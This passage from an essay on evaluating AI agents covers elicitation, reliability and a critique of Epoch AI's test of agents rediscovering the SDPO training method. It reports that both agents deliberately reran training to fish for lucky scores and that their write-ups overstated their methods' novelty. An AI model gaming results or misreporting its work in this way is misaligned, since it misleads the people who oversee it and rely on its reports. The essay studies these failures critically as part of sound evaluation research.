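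Evaluators still have to decide when to stop trying. For those looking for dangerous abilities, METR (2024) proposed a compromise in which they do some basic elicitation, then sort the remaining failures by how easily more work would be likely to fix them. A badly formatted answer and a plan that makes no sense would then count differently, even though both scored zero. The sorting depends on judgment, and ARC-AGI-3 gives a reason for caution, since failures that looked like poor reasoning in May 2026 may have partly come from lost memory. But missing a dangerous ability is usually worse than wrongly reporting one, so it makes sense to treat an easily fixed failure as close to a success.

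### Failures that matter whatever their cause

If the test conditions match the conditions of use, a high failure rate is a reason not to rely on the system, even without further controls. A customer whose coding agent deletes the wrong file doesn't much care whether the model or the harness was at fault, though the cause matters to whoever has to fix it.

Researchers at Princeton University argue that such failures are worth measuring for their own sake. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, as users do all the time. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed, but accuracy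 can clearly rise without a similar gain in reliability.

The same researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate otherwise. The severity of its errors also matters, since one unauthorised purchase can do more harm than many badly formatted reports.

This argument holds only if the test conditions are ordinary. A customer learns nothing from a test with a 256-token limit if the product allows 64,000. The argument also doesn't support claims about ability, since a company could sensibly refuse to deploy a model over a failure that a better harness would fix next month.

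### A live case: Epoch AI's rediscovery test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, reports a failure in a test of two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to invent a way of improving an already trained model that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper because it was too recent.

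Neither agent's technique came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the gain by a generous estimate, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements due to luck across repeated runs, that share fell to 15%.

The test does well on the early checks. The problem has a solution, because people found one. The grade is a share of the human gain, so it can record partial progress, and Epoch published both the generous figure and the strict one. Epoch also read the transcripts, checking the apparent successes as carefully as the failures. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

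Epoch also made a good attempt to separate inventing a method from carrying it out. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, and in a separate experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results.

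If models fall short even when they know the method, a lack of ideas can't be the only reason they fall short without it. Owen and Bye likewise conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. The set-up could also be holding the agents back. Running the original SDPO code with the same machines and budget would test this. If it reproduced the published gain, the shortfall would be due to the agents, not the set-up.

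It is unclear whether another harness would help. The research case studies, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, provide some indirect evidence that it might not, since nearly all the failures there remained after a change of harness. But those were other projects with different demands.

The headline figures also lack uncertainty intervals. The agents exploited chance variation, which suggests that intervals would matter. Repeating such a test takes a lot of computing but is possible. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by 18 models, several per model, at the narrower research task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Its longest runs used eight GPUs for eight days (1,536 GPU-hours), about half of what Epoch gave each agent. Ten attempts by each of Epoch's two agents would take up to 60,000 GPU-hours.

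The human comparison is the weakest part. SDPO is a published success, and researchers rarely publish ideas that didn't work, so the comparison sets the agents' attempts against a human idea selected because it worked. A fairer control would give several human researchers the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count how many reached SDPO's gain. If most of them fell short too, the agents' 15% would be weaker evidence of a limit specific to agents.

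Epoch's test also used only one paper, and more papers would show whether SDPO was unusually hard to rediscover. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a similar design with five papers, withholding their methods and dividing the work into 39 smaller tasks. But each paper is useful only until models train on it. Epoch found that the newer models it tested had already learned the answer, so testing them for invention would take a still newer paper. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test.

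The evidence is strong that these two agents failed and that nobody should accept their research reports unchecked. Both write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were, and a person had to check the work to discover this. That is a problem for anyone who wants to leave research to these agents, even if a better harness would have led to a better method. METR had already concluded in June, on other grounds, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The evidence that the models can't invent a comparable method is weaker, and will stay weaker until someone repeats the runs, tries another harness and gives people the same task.
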